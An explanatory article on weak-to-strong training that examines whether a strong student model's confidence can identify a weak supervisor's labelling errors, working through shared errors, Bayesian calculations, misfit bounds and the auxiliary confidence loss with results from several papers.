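# Can a strong model's confidence reveal a weak supervisor's labelling errors?

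## What is weak-to-strong training, and what would it mean to catch a supervisor's mistake?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model, the weak supervisor, labels the data used to train a more capable model, the strong student. Some of these weak labels are wrong. Students still tend to end up more accurate than their supervisors, and a student that does must be right on some questions its supervisor got wrong. Anyone who could identify those questions without already having the answers could use the student to find errors in its own training data.

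Weak-to-strong training grew out of a worry that people may be unable to supervise very capable models. Developers steer AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly. This depends on raters who can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an imagined assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human rater could reliably judge for safety or for faithfulness to the user's request. The team, at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to experiment on, so it used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same substitution.

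Ideally, the student already has the relevant knowledge and the weak labels only need to draw it out. But the student may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including its mistakes.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues ran the following steps on 22 public language datasets, and most later work copies them.

1. Take a set of questions with correct answers and split it in half, keeping questions that share a premise in the same half.
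2. Train a small pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of text) on the first half, with the correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Let the supervisor label the second half, which it has never seen, and train a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect labels.

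All 22 tasks have yes/no answers. A multiple-choice science question is split into several items, each asking the model whether one candidate answer is correct. Right and wrong candidates appear in equal numbers, so guessing scores 50%. The weak label is usually a probability. If the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.7, for example, the student is trained towards 0.7. The experiments also covered chess puzzles and a proprietary dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

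### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for a student is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

For example, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46.

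A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling. The score is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension task, one of the GPT-2-supervised students scored 62.2% and its supervisor scored 64.9%, which gives a PGR of −0.11. That student was trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, an added term that rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels.

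PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, the SciQ student beat its supervisor by only 4.3 points, yet the PGR barely moved (0.45). PGR is also a net figure. A student can reach 0.46 by fixing many supervisor errors while adding many of its own, or by fixing fewer and adding almost none, so students with the same PGR can differ greatly as error detectors.

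### Where the analogy with human supervisors breaks

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up may inflate the student's performance. Both matter for error detection because they make it easier for the student to be right where the supervisor is wrong.

One difference is the ease of imitation. A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, errors included. A large language model has had no comparable practice at predicting a small one. To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question. The student's advantage nearly vanished, with average PGR falling from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, since human raters don't write their labels into the question.

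Pretraining leakage may also explain part of the student's apparent improvement over its supervisor. The student's pretraining text already contains human answers to many of the test questions, or similar ones, so the student may be recalling what competent people wrote. For a task beyond any human, there would be no such answers to recall. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy on this test, supplied the labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect can appear without leaked answers, at least on one image dataset.

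In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students built on early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, while students built on later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. This shows that the student's advantage in language models comes from pretraining, but not whether the useful part is general skill or leaked answers.

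These experiments also differ from real oversight because the experimenters have the correct answers. Nobody could compute a PGR for a task that no human can mark. This matters for interpreting a striking recent result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR back each time, and a real overseer would have no such feedback. The best method also had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic.

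### Whose confidence, and when

Student confidence is the probability the student assigns to its own answer. On a yes/no item, a student that assigns 0.05 to "correct" is answering "incorrect" with confidence 0.95. If the weak label leans towards "correct", the student's answer is a confident disagreement.

"The student" is ambiguous here, because the same model gives different probabilities at different points in its training.

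Before any weak training, the pretrained model has never seen the weak labels, so it can't have copied them. One method found by the agents of Wen and colleagues gives this model each comparison in several phrasings and in both orders, measures how strongly it favours one side, and moves away from the weak label where that label looks unreliable. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. When the team tried it on production data for Claude Sonnet 4, the pretrained model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. The team suspects its own crude prompting, which forced a one-token choice between A and B. That may well be right, but the result also shows a weakness of consulting a student before weak training, which is that it may have knowledge the prompts don't bring out.

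Partway through training, the student has learned the task but may not yet have learned the supervisor's mistakes. On chat preferences, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. In those cases, a version of the student from partway through training is more accurate than the finished model, but finding the most accurate version requires correct labels.

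The fully trained student is best adapted to the task format, but its training has pushed it to agree with the labels it now has to check. Training it on half of the weak labels and measuring its confidence on the other half partly solves this problem. The student may still have learned the supervisor's labelling patterns if they are regular enough to carry over to new items.

### Four cases

On a yes/no item, the supervisor and the student can each be right or wrong.

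| Case | Supervisor | Student | Visible as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | agreement |
| Supervisor error | wrong | right | disagreement |
| Student error | right | wrong | disagreement |
| Shared error | wrong | wrong | agreement |

When a task has only two possible answers and the supervisor and student disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the supervisor's error looks like a correct label. Catching a supervisor's mistake therefore means identifying the disagreements in which the supervisor is wrong, and this can't uncover the errors they share. *Trust Functions*, a 2026 paper on filtering weak labels, similarly treats working out which weak labels are correct as the key challenge.

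Burns and colleagues found that, after plain training, the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Both figures include the items that both models got right, so in those cases shared errors must have outnumbered the errors that only the student made.

For *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They sorted the test items by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong ceiling, the student model trained on correct labels instead, was right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time and gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1%. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling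 wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Because a small model can be right where a larger one is wrong, a student's disagreement with its supervisor doesn't always mean the supervisor made a mistake.

The errors a student inherits from its supervisor also depend on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes the student as inheriting the error components it can represent, while it may filter out the rest. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that models' mistakes grow more alike as accuracy rises. They compared models of similar ability, so the result doesn't directly apply to a weak-strong pair, but it is a reason to expect shared errors to persist as both models improve.

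### Hard for whom?

Papers on this topic often make claims about "hard items", which can mean three things. Some items are hard for the supervisor but easy for the student, and the student's confident disagreement should be most useful on these. Others are hard for the student but easy for the supervisor, so the student's objections are mostly to good labels. Items that are hard for both lead to shared errors, and to disagreements that neither model has much basis for.

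Researchers measure difficulty in ways that don't quite match any of these. For chess, Burns and colleagues used each puzzle's rating, which is based on human players' successes and failures. For language tasks, they used the model size above which models consistently answer the item correctly. They also built a ranking by repeatedly asking GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. That ranking tracked human difficulty levels on maths problems but not much on some language tasks, where GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even though the extra context may help a small model.

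Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They also used a model-based measure, which is how well models predict an item's label after training on increasing amounts of data. They warn that human and model difficulty may not correlate strongly. A result on items that are hard for a small model may therefore not hold for items that are hard for people. Lang and colleagues estimate difficulty for the student, using a trained score called P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer.

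Expert review, meaning a check by a costlier and more reliable labeller, gives better labels, but not perfect ones. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong.

### Measuring detection

Suppose 300 of a supervisor's 1,000 labels are wrong. A rule that flags every disagreement where the student's confidence is above 0.9 flags 200 labels, and 150 of those are wrong. The rule's precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 75%. Its recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags, here 50%. If the student shares 100 of the 300 errors, no rule that relies on disagreement can have recall above 67%.

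Precision and recall change with the threshold, but AUROC does not depend on one. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over all labels, disagreement between the student and the supervisor can score well even if the student's confidence adds nothing to it. Only an AUROC restricted to disagreements, comparing supervisor errors with student errors, tests confidence itself.

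A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. A score can rank items well and still be badly calibrated. It can also be calibrated on average but far too high on items where the student and supervisor disagree, because the many easy items dominate the average. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that tie the student's calibration to the supervisor's, and warns against training so long that the student overfits the weak labels.

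A good PGR leaves two questions open. When the student and supervisor disagree, is the student more confident when the supervisor is wrong than when the student is wrong, even on items that are hard for both? And if an expert can check only a small fraction of the labels, would checking those the student confidently disagrees with find more mistakes than checking a random sample of the same size?

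## How much does a disagreement between student and supervisor tell us?

When a student contradicts a weak label on a yes/no item, either the student or the supervisor is wrong. How often it is the supervisor can be calculated from each model's accuracy and the number of errors they share, without using the student's confidence.

### Counting the errors

The supervisor has accuracy $a_w$, the student has accuracy $a_s$, and both are wrong on a share $e$ of all items, the shared-error rate. The supervisor alone is wrong on a share $u = 1 - a_w - e$, and the student alone on $v = 1 - a_s - e$. The disagreement rate is $d = u + v$.

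Subtracting gives $u - v = a_s - a_w$, because the shared errors cancel. So $u = (d + a_s - a_w)/2$. Dividing $u$ by $d$ gives the precision of a rule that flags every disagreement, and dividing it by the supervisor's error rate gives the recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_s - a_w}{2d} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = 1 - \frac{e}{1 - a_w}$$

Here are two invented cases, one for a whole dataset and one for its hard items.

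| | All items | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Student accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Shared errors | 6% | 25% |
| Disagreement rate | 18% | 25% |
| Precision | 78% | 60% |
| Recall | 70% | 37.5% |
| Wrong labels among agreements | 7% | 33% |

On 1,000 items from the whole dataset, the student contradicts 180 labels, and 140 of those are wrong. On 1,000 hard items, it contradicts 250 labels, of which 150 are wrong, and accepts the other 750, of which 250 are wrong. A label that the student accepts is fairly safe to trust in the whole dataset but has a one in three chance of being wrong among the hard items.

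By the precision formula, a disagreement is more likely to be the supervisor's error than the student's only if the student is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, precision is 50% at any disagreement rate, and if the student is less accurate, it is wrong in most disagreements. The student has to be more accurate on the items being checked, since its higher overall accuracy may come entirely from easy items.

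If the student and supervisor are both 80% accurate on a task with two possible labels, half of the supervisor's labels are wrong where the models disagree, compared with a fifth of its labels overall. A disagreement can therefore be a useful warning that a label may be wrong, even though it doesn't show which model is right.

Precision and recall also trade off as the number of shared errors changes. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 90% accurate and they share no errors, they disagree on 30% of items, recall is 100% and precision is 67%. If every student error is also a supervisor error, they disagree on only 10% of items, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. A student that is nearly always right when it disagrees may therefore miss half of the bad labels.

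Estimating the accuracies and the shared-error rate requires some items with trustworthy labels, but measuring $d$ does not.

### How many errors do models share?

We can fill in the table with measurements from Goel and colleagues. Averaged over their 15 yes/no tasks and 12 model pairs, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of test items and the strong ceiling, the large model trained on correct answers, on 86.3%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2%, so both were wrong on the remaining 10.8%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a disagreement rate of 12.9%, a precision of about 78% and a recall of about 48%, so disagreement with even the strong ceiling would have exposed fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

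The student that learned from weak labels does worse than that, with an accuracy of 82.5%. Its accuracy in each of the four groups (supervisor right or wrong, ceiling right or wrong) suggests that the supervisor was wrong in roughly two-thirds of their disagreements, and that the disagreements included about 40% of the supervisor's errors. Both estimates are rough because they come from averages over very different tasks.

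If the errors of supervisor and ceiling were independent, the two would share mistakes on about 2.8% of items instead of 10.8%. Some of the excess comes from pooling easy tasks with hard ones. To compare pairs of different accuracy, Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Independence gives 0 and perfect overlap gives 1. The averages above give about 0.55. The two invented cases give 0.31 and 0.47, so if anything they understate the overlap.

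Goel and colleagues used a version of this score that takes the models' probabilities into account. They found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

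Not every disagreement reflects a difference in knowledge. When Goel and colleagues trained on a different random half of the data, about a tenth of the predictions flipped. That is a lot compared with a disagreement rate of 12.9%, so a single training run will flag some labels by chance.

Newer models share errors too. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying passages from financial documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages. They shared 27 of these errors, so each model could have corrected 8 of the other's. If their errors were independent, they would have shared two or three. The test can't show whether the shared errors come from common training data or from ambiguous passages, which may not have a clear right answer. Still, only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so most of the passages that both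 models got wrong were not impossible to classify correctly.

### Adding the student's confidence

The counting above treats all disagreements alike. Confidence should help to sort them, and Bayes' rule shows by how much under ideal conditions.

Suppose the student contradicts a weak label with confidence $c$. If the student is right, the supervisor has made an error, which it does with probability $1 - a_w$. If the student is wrong, the supervisor has labelled the item correctly, which it does with probability $a_w$. Bayes' rule multiplies the student's own odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

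$$\text{odds that the weak label is wrong} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a_w}{a_w}$$

When the student contradicts a label with confidence $c = 0.9$, the odds that the label is wrong are 9 to 1 before accounting for the supervisor's accuracy $a_w$. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, so the label is wrong with probability 69%. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the odds fall only to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The label is more likely wrong than right only when the student's confidence exceeds the supervisor's accuracy ($c > a_w$). If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, a label that the student contradicts with 0.9 confidence is still right about two times in three.

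A single accuracy figure can be misleading when the supervisor favours one answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) applies Bayes' rule to a human labeller and a classifier, and describes the labeller by a confusion matrix, which records how often the labeller gives each label for each true answer. A supervisor that accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 65% of incorrect ones is 80% accurate when there are equal numbers of each. If it accepts an answer that the student rejects with 0.9 confidence, the label has a 77% chance of being wrong. If it rejects an answer that the student accepts with the same confidence, the chance is 41%. Its rejections are more reliable because it rarely rejects a correct answer.

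The same logic applies when the weak labels are probabilities. If the supervisor's probabilities are calibrated, its probability for the item can replace $a_w$. When the student contradicts a label with confidence 0.9, the label has an 88% chance of being wrong if the supervisor gave it probability 0.55, and a 32% chance if the supervisor gave it 0.95.

### When the Bayes rule fails

The rule holds if the student is calibrated, has not seen the weak label, and makes errors that are independent of the supervisor's, given the true answer. Real students can break all of these conditions.

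Calibration matters most on hard items. Suppose the student is right on only 65% of the hard items where its stated confidence is 0.9. When it disagrees with a supervisor that is 60% accurate, the chance that the supervisor's label is wrong is 55%, not the 86% implied by the stated confidence. The classifier in the 2021 paper has the same problem, and the remedy there is to learn a mapping from the model's probabilities to calibrated ones. This requires examples with known answers, and a mapping that works for the average item can still be wrong for hard ones.

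A student that has trained on the label has already moved towards it, so the Bayes rule would count the label twice. Any error the student has copied also no longer appears as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues found that, where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling right, the student answered correctly on 71.9% of fresh test items but only about 56% of the items it had trained on.

Dependence between the student's and supervisor's errors can raise or lower the probability that the label is wrong when they disagree. In the all-items case, the Bayes rule gives 69% for a student that is right 90% of the time, but the direct count gave 78%. The figures differ because the student and supervisor share errors. When that student is wrong, the supervisor is right only 40% of the time instead of 80%, so fewer of the student's mistakes show up as disagreements. As long as the student is the more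 accurate model, this overlap makes each disagreement stronger evidence against the label, but it also leaves more bad labels among the agreements.

Shared difficulty has the opposite effect. A student is usually most confident on easy items, and the supervisor tends to do well on those too. If the supervisor is right on 80% of all items but on 90% of the items where the student's confidence is 0.9, the chance that a contradicted label on those items is wrong is 50%, rather than the 69% implied by the supervisor's overall accuracy. The rule should therefore set $a_w$ to the supervisor's accuracy on similar items, which is harder to estimate than its overall accuracy.

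### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree, so disagreement reveals some shared errors. Recall is 1 minus the ratio of the rate of identical errors to $1 - a_w$. But a student that contradicts a wrong label may also be wrong. If the all-items case has four options and the models choose the same wrong answer in 60% of their shared errors, the disagreement rate rises to about 20%. Where the models disagree, the label is wrong on 80% of items but the student is right on only 69%, so adopting the student's answer would leave some detected errors uncorrected.

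The Bayes calculation also changes, because it now depends on how much probability the student gives to the supervisor's answer. Suppose there are four options, the supervisor is 80% accurate with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, and the student has 0.9 confidence in a different answer. If the student spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other three options, the label is wrong with probability 71%. If it puts all of the 0.1 on the supervisor's answer, the probability is 43%.

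When two language models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, against a third for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the team accounted for shared developers and architectures.

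Kim and colleagues also used strong models as markers, counting an answer as right if it matched the marker's own. Every marker overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. A student that marks its supervisor's labels also misses the errors they share. In the invented hard subset, it would put the supervisor's accuracy at 75% when the true figure is 60%.

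Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Some wrong options are tempting, and that alone would make models agree on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict. They also measured how different two models' outputs are by testing how much one model's text helps to compress the other's. The excess agreement was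 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance. A student that differs from its supervisor in this way might expose more errors, but the study found only a correlation across model pairs and did not test weak-to-strong training.

### Misfit: the version for numerical labels

For labels that are numbers, such as an essay score, there is a theorem that links disagreement to improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure every error as an average squared difference. The student keeps its pretrained internal representation fixed and fits a final layer to the weak labels. Whatever distance remains between its predictions and those labels is the misfit. They prove that

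$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

so the student's gain is at least its misfit. The theorem has conditions. The student must be able to express the true answers exactly. The functions it can choose from must form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. And the student must find the member closest to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs, not just a sample.

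In the proof, fitting the weak labels projects the supervisor's function onto the set of functions the student can express, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Because the truth lies in that set, a version of Pythagoras' theorem shows that the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus that from student to truth. In effect, the student drops the part of the supervisor's error that it can't express.

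The theorem is about averages, so the total disagreement gives the size of the improvement, but individual disagreements don't necessarily show which labels are wrong. Suppose two items both have a true value of 5, the supervisor labels them 5 and 9, and the student can give only one number for both. The student's best fit to the labels is 7. The supervisor's average squared error is 8, the student's is 4 and the misfit is 4, so the gain equals the misfit, as the theorem allows. But the student differs from the supervisor by 2 on both items, even though the first label was correct.

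Charikar and colleagues found that gain closely tracked misfit in simulations and in predictions of molecular properties. When they swapped the roles, so that the "student" had the poorer representation, misfit tracked how much accuracy it lost. As in the coin-flip problem, the same amount of disagreement can mean a gain or a loss, depending on which model is better. The correction terms can also be large. On ESOL, a small dataset of molecules, misfit exceeded the supervisor's own error for several supervisors, so without those terms the bound would put the student's error below zero.

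*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is higher when a model gives the true answer a lower probability. The method swaps the student and supervisor from their usual order in the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are that depends on their order. It also averages many final layers, 100 in the experiments, and the error in the bound shrinks as that number grows.

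The guarantee covers loss, so accuracy may not improve. A student that lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.6 greatly reduces its loss but still gives the wrong answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and its larger versions as students. Larger students had more misfit and lower loss, but the misfit was consistently bigger than the gain, so the inequality failed. They trace much of this to the first condition, because even students trained on correct labels could not express the true answers exactly. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, the gain matched the misfit much more closely.

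Without that condition, the misfit may not show whether training on the weak labels helps or hurts. *Accuracy Is Not Value* describes two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and student predictions, and therefore the same misfit of 1. Only the true answers differ. Training on the weak labels reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without correct answers, no method can tell these worlds apart, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so any method will get the direction of the change wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

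## What does the confidence-boosting loss do, and does it help the student resist supervisor errors?

Plain weak-to-strong training penalises the student for every disagreement with its supervisor, even when the student is right. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed the auxiliary confidence loss, which reduces this penalty by mixing the student's current answer into the label it trains on. The loss does this whether or not the student's answer is correct, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees.

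### How the loss works

For a yes/no item, let $s$ be the probability the student gives to "correct", and $w$ the weak label. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(w, s) + \alpha\,H(h, s)$$

$H$ is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability $s$ equals the target. The second target, $h$, is the student's own prediction turned into a hard answer: 1 if $s$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 if it isn't. The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

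$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot \text{student's hard answer}$$

Burns and colleagues raise the weight $\alpha$ linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, so the student learns mostly from the weak labels at first. The weight ends at 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The threshold $t$ is the median of the student's predictions in the current batch of 32 items, so half of the batch becomes 1 and half becomes 0. This uses the fact that right and wrong answers are equally common in the data. Without this balancing, a student that started to favour one answer could keep reinforcing that bias. The balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped a lot in a few. Because the threshold is a median, the "student's answer" in the formula depends on the rest of the batch. If the student gives more than half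 of the batch a probability above 0.8, an item at 0.8 counts as "incorrect", although the student leans towards "correct".

The idea is older than language models. In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004, penalises uncertain predictions. The most similar earlier method is a 2014 one by Reed and colleagues for training on noisy labels, which blends each label with the model's current prediction. That method is called bootstrapping, but in weak-to-strong research the word usually means training a chain of models, each supervised by the one before.

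### One disputed item

Suppose the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.8, and the batch median is about 0.5. The student's hard answer is then 1.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 0.2 | pulled to the supervisor's side |
| 0.25 (during warm-up) | 0.4 | pulled to the supervisor's side, less strongly |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | loses some confidence but keeps its answer |
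| 0.75 | 0.8 | left alone |

The target rises above 0.5 once $\alpha$ passes 0.375, which happens 10% of the way through training for the largest students and 15% for the others. Until then, the weak label can reverse the student's answer. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the label can lower the student's confidence in its answer on this item but can't reverse the answer.

The outcome therefore depends on which answer the student favours when the warm-up ends. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the same weak label gives a target of 0.6 if the student leans towards "correct" and 0.1 if it leans towards "incorrect".

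This calculation does not depend on the true answer. If the right answer is "incorrect", the supervisor's label is right and the student's 0.8 is an error, but the loss protects the student's prediction just as much as it would if the student were right.

Despite its name, the loss also ignores how confident the student is. A student at 0.55 and a student at 0.99 both get a hard answer of 1, so with $\alpha = 0.75$ both have a target of 0.8. Training therefore raises the first student's confidence and lowers the second's. If the student fitted its targets perfectly, you could tell from its final probability which answer it had chosen and what the weak label was, but not how sure it had been. Real students don't fit that closely after two passes through the data, so some of the original differences in confidence probably remain. Still, anyone who wants to use confidence to find bad labels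 should measure it on items the student hasn't trained on with this loss.

### The 2023 results

On 22 yes/no language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, GPT-4. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 reached roughly GPT-3.5's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning alone does not explain the gain at the largest size.

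The gain depended heavily on the gap between the models. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also did little or hurt performance on some tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Other methods did best on the other two kinds of task: a chain of intermediate models for chess puzzles, and extra training on the conversation text without the ratings for chat preferences.

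### Agreement, split by whether the supervisor was right

To find out whether the loss stops students from copying their supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items. They plotted this agreement over all items, over items the supervisor got right, and over items it got wrong.

The split plots correspond to the detection measures defined earlier. Agreement on items the supervisor labels incorrectly is the share of supervisor errors that the student repeats, which is 1 minus the recall of a rule that flags every disagreement. Agreement on items the supervisor labels correctly is the share of correct labels that this rule leaves unflagged. A student that resists errors well should have low agreement on the first group and high agreement on the second.

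The confidence loss considerably lowered students' overall agreement with the supervisor, mostly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. To see how such a change affects detection, suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 items and gets 800 right.

| | Plain training | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 70% | 45% |
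| Labels the student contradicts | 100 | 166 |
| Contradicted labels that are wrong | 60 | 110 |
| Student accuracy | 82% | 85.4% |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 83.4% |

Recall rises from 30% to 55%, and precision rises from 60% to 66%.

In the second column, the student agrees with the supervisor less often than it gives the correct answer. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few of the settings where the loss worked best. On a yes/no task, agreement and accuracy both include the items that both models get right. Agreement also includes the errors they share, and accuracy also includes the supervisor errors that the student corrects. So if agreement is lower than accuracy, the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors, and those errors show up as disagreements.

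Part of the resistance comes from size alone. Even with plain training, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This is likely because a smaller model's mistakes are hard for a large pretrained model to learn from limited data.

Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess puzzles and chat preferences, but the students gained much less from it on those tasks. On chess, accuracy levelled off as students grew while agreement kept falling, so many of the extra disagreements must have been the student's own errors, or cases where the two models chose different wrong moves. A fall in overall agreement therefore doesn't show that a student is correcting its supervisor. Measuring agreement separately for the supervisor's correct and incorrect labels does show this, but it requires knowing the correct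 answers.

### Later tests on open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested the loss with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used the 2023 tasks and a few others, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and scored the models by AUROC instead of accuracy. After they dropped four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, the loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21.

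The reported significance tests gave only weak support, with $p = 0.135$ on a paired t-test and $p = 0.079$ on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Both take the size of each difference into account. A test that only counted how many datasets improved would give about 0.013, so the drops on the five datasets that got worse must have been larger than the typical gain. The confidence-boosting loss seems to help a little on most datasets and hurt noticeably on a few.

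This is consistent with the 2023 results. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the 2023 plots, assuming that pretraining computation grows with the square of model size. By that estimate, the student used only about 250 times as much pretraining computation as its supervisor, and the loss had made little difference in that range in 2023 either. The largest gap in the 2023 experiments was about ten-million-fold.

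Lang and colleagues tested the loss as a baseline, with Qwen-14B as the student. The GPT-2 supervisor was about 65% accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ, but the loss raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ and lowered it by 3.7 points on BoolQ.

The difference probably depends on how far the student already outperformed its supervisor. With plain training, the student beat its supervisor by 13 points on SciQ but by only 1 point on BoolQ. A student that barely beats its supervisor is right in only slightly more than half of their disagreements, so protecting its answers from the supervisor's labels gains almost nothing. The student could learn BoolQ, since the strong ceiling was 89.9%, but training on GPT-2's labels didn't bring out that ability.

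With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, which is better than GPT-2, the loss raised BoolQ accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. On CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading, the loss added 1.4 points with GPT-2 and nothing with Qwen-1.8B. Gains this small are hard to interpret because the tables don't show how much accuracy varied across training runs.

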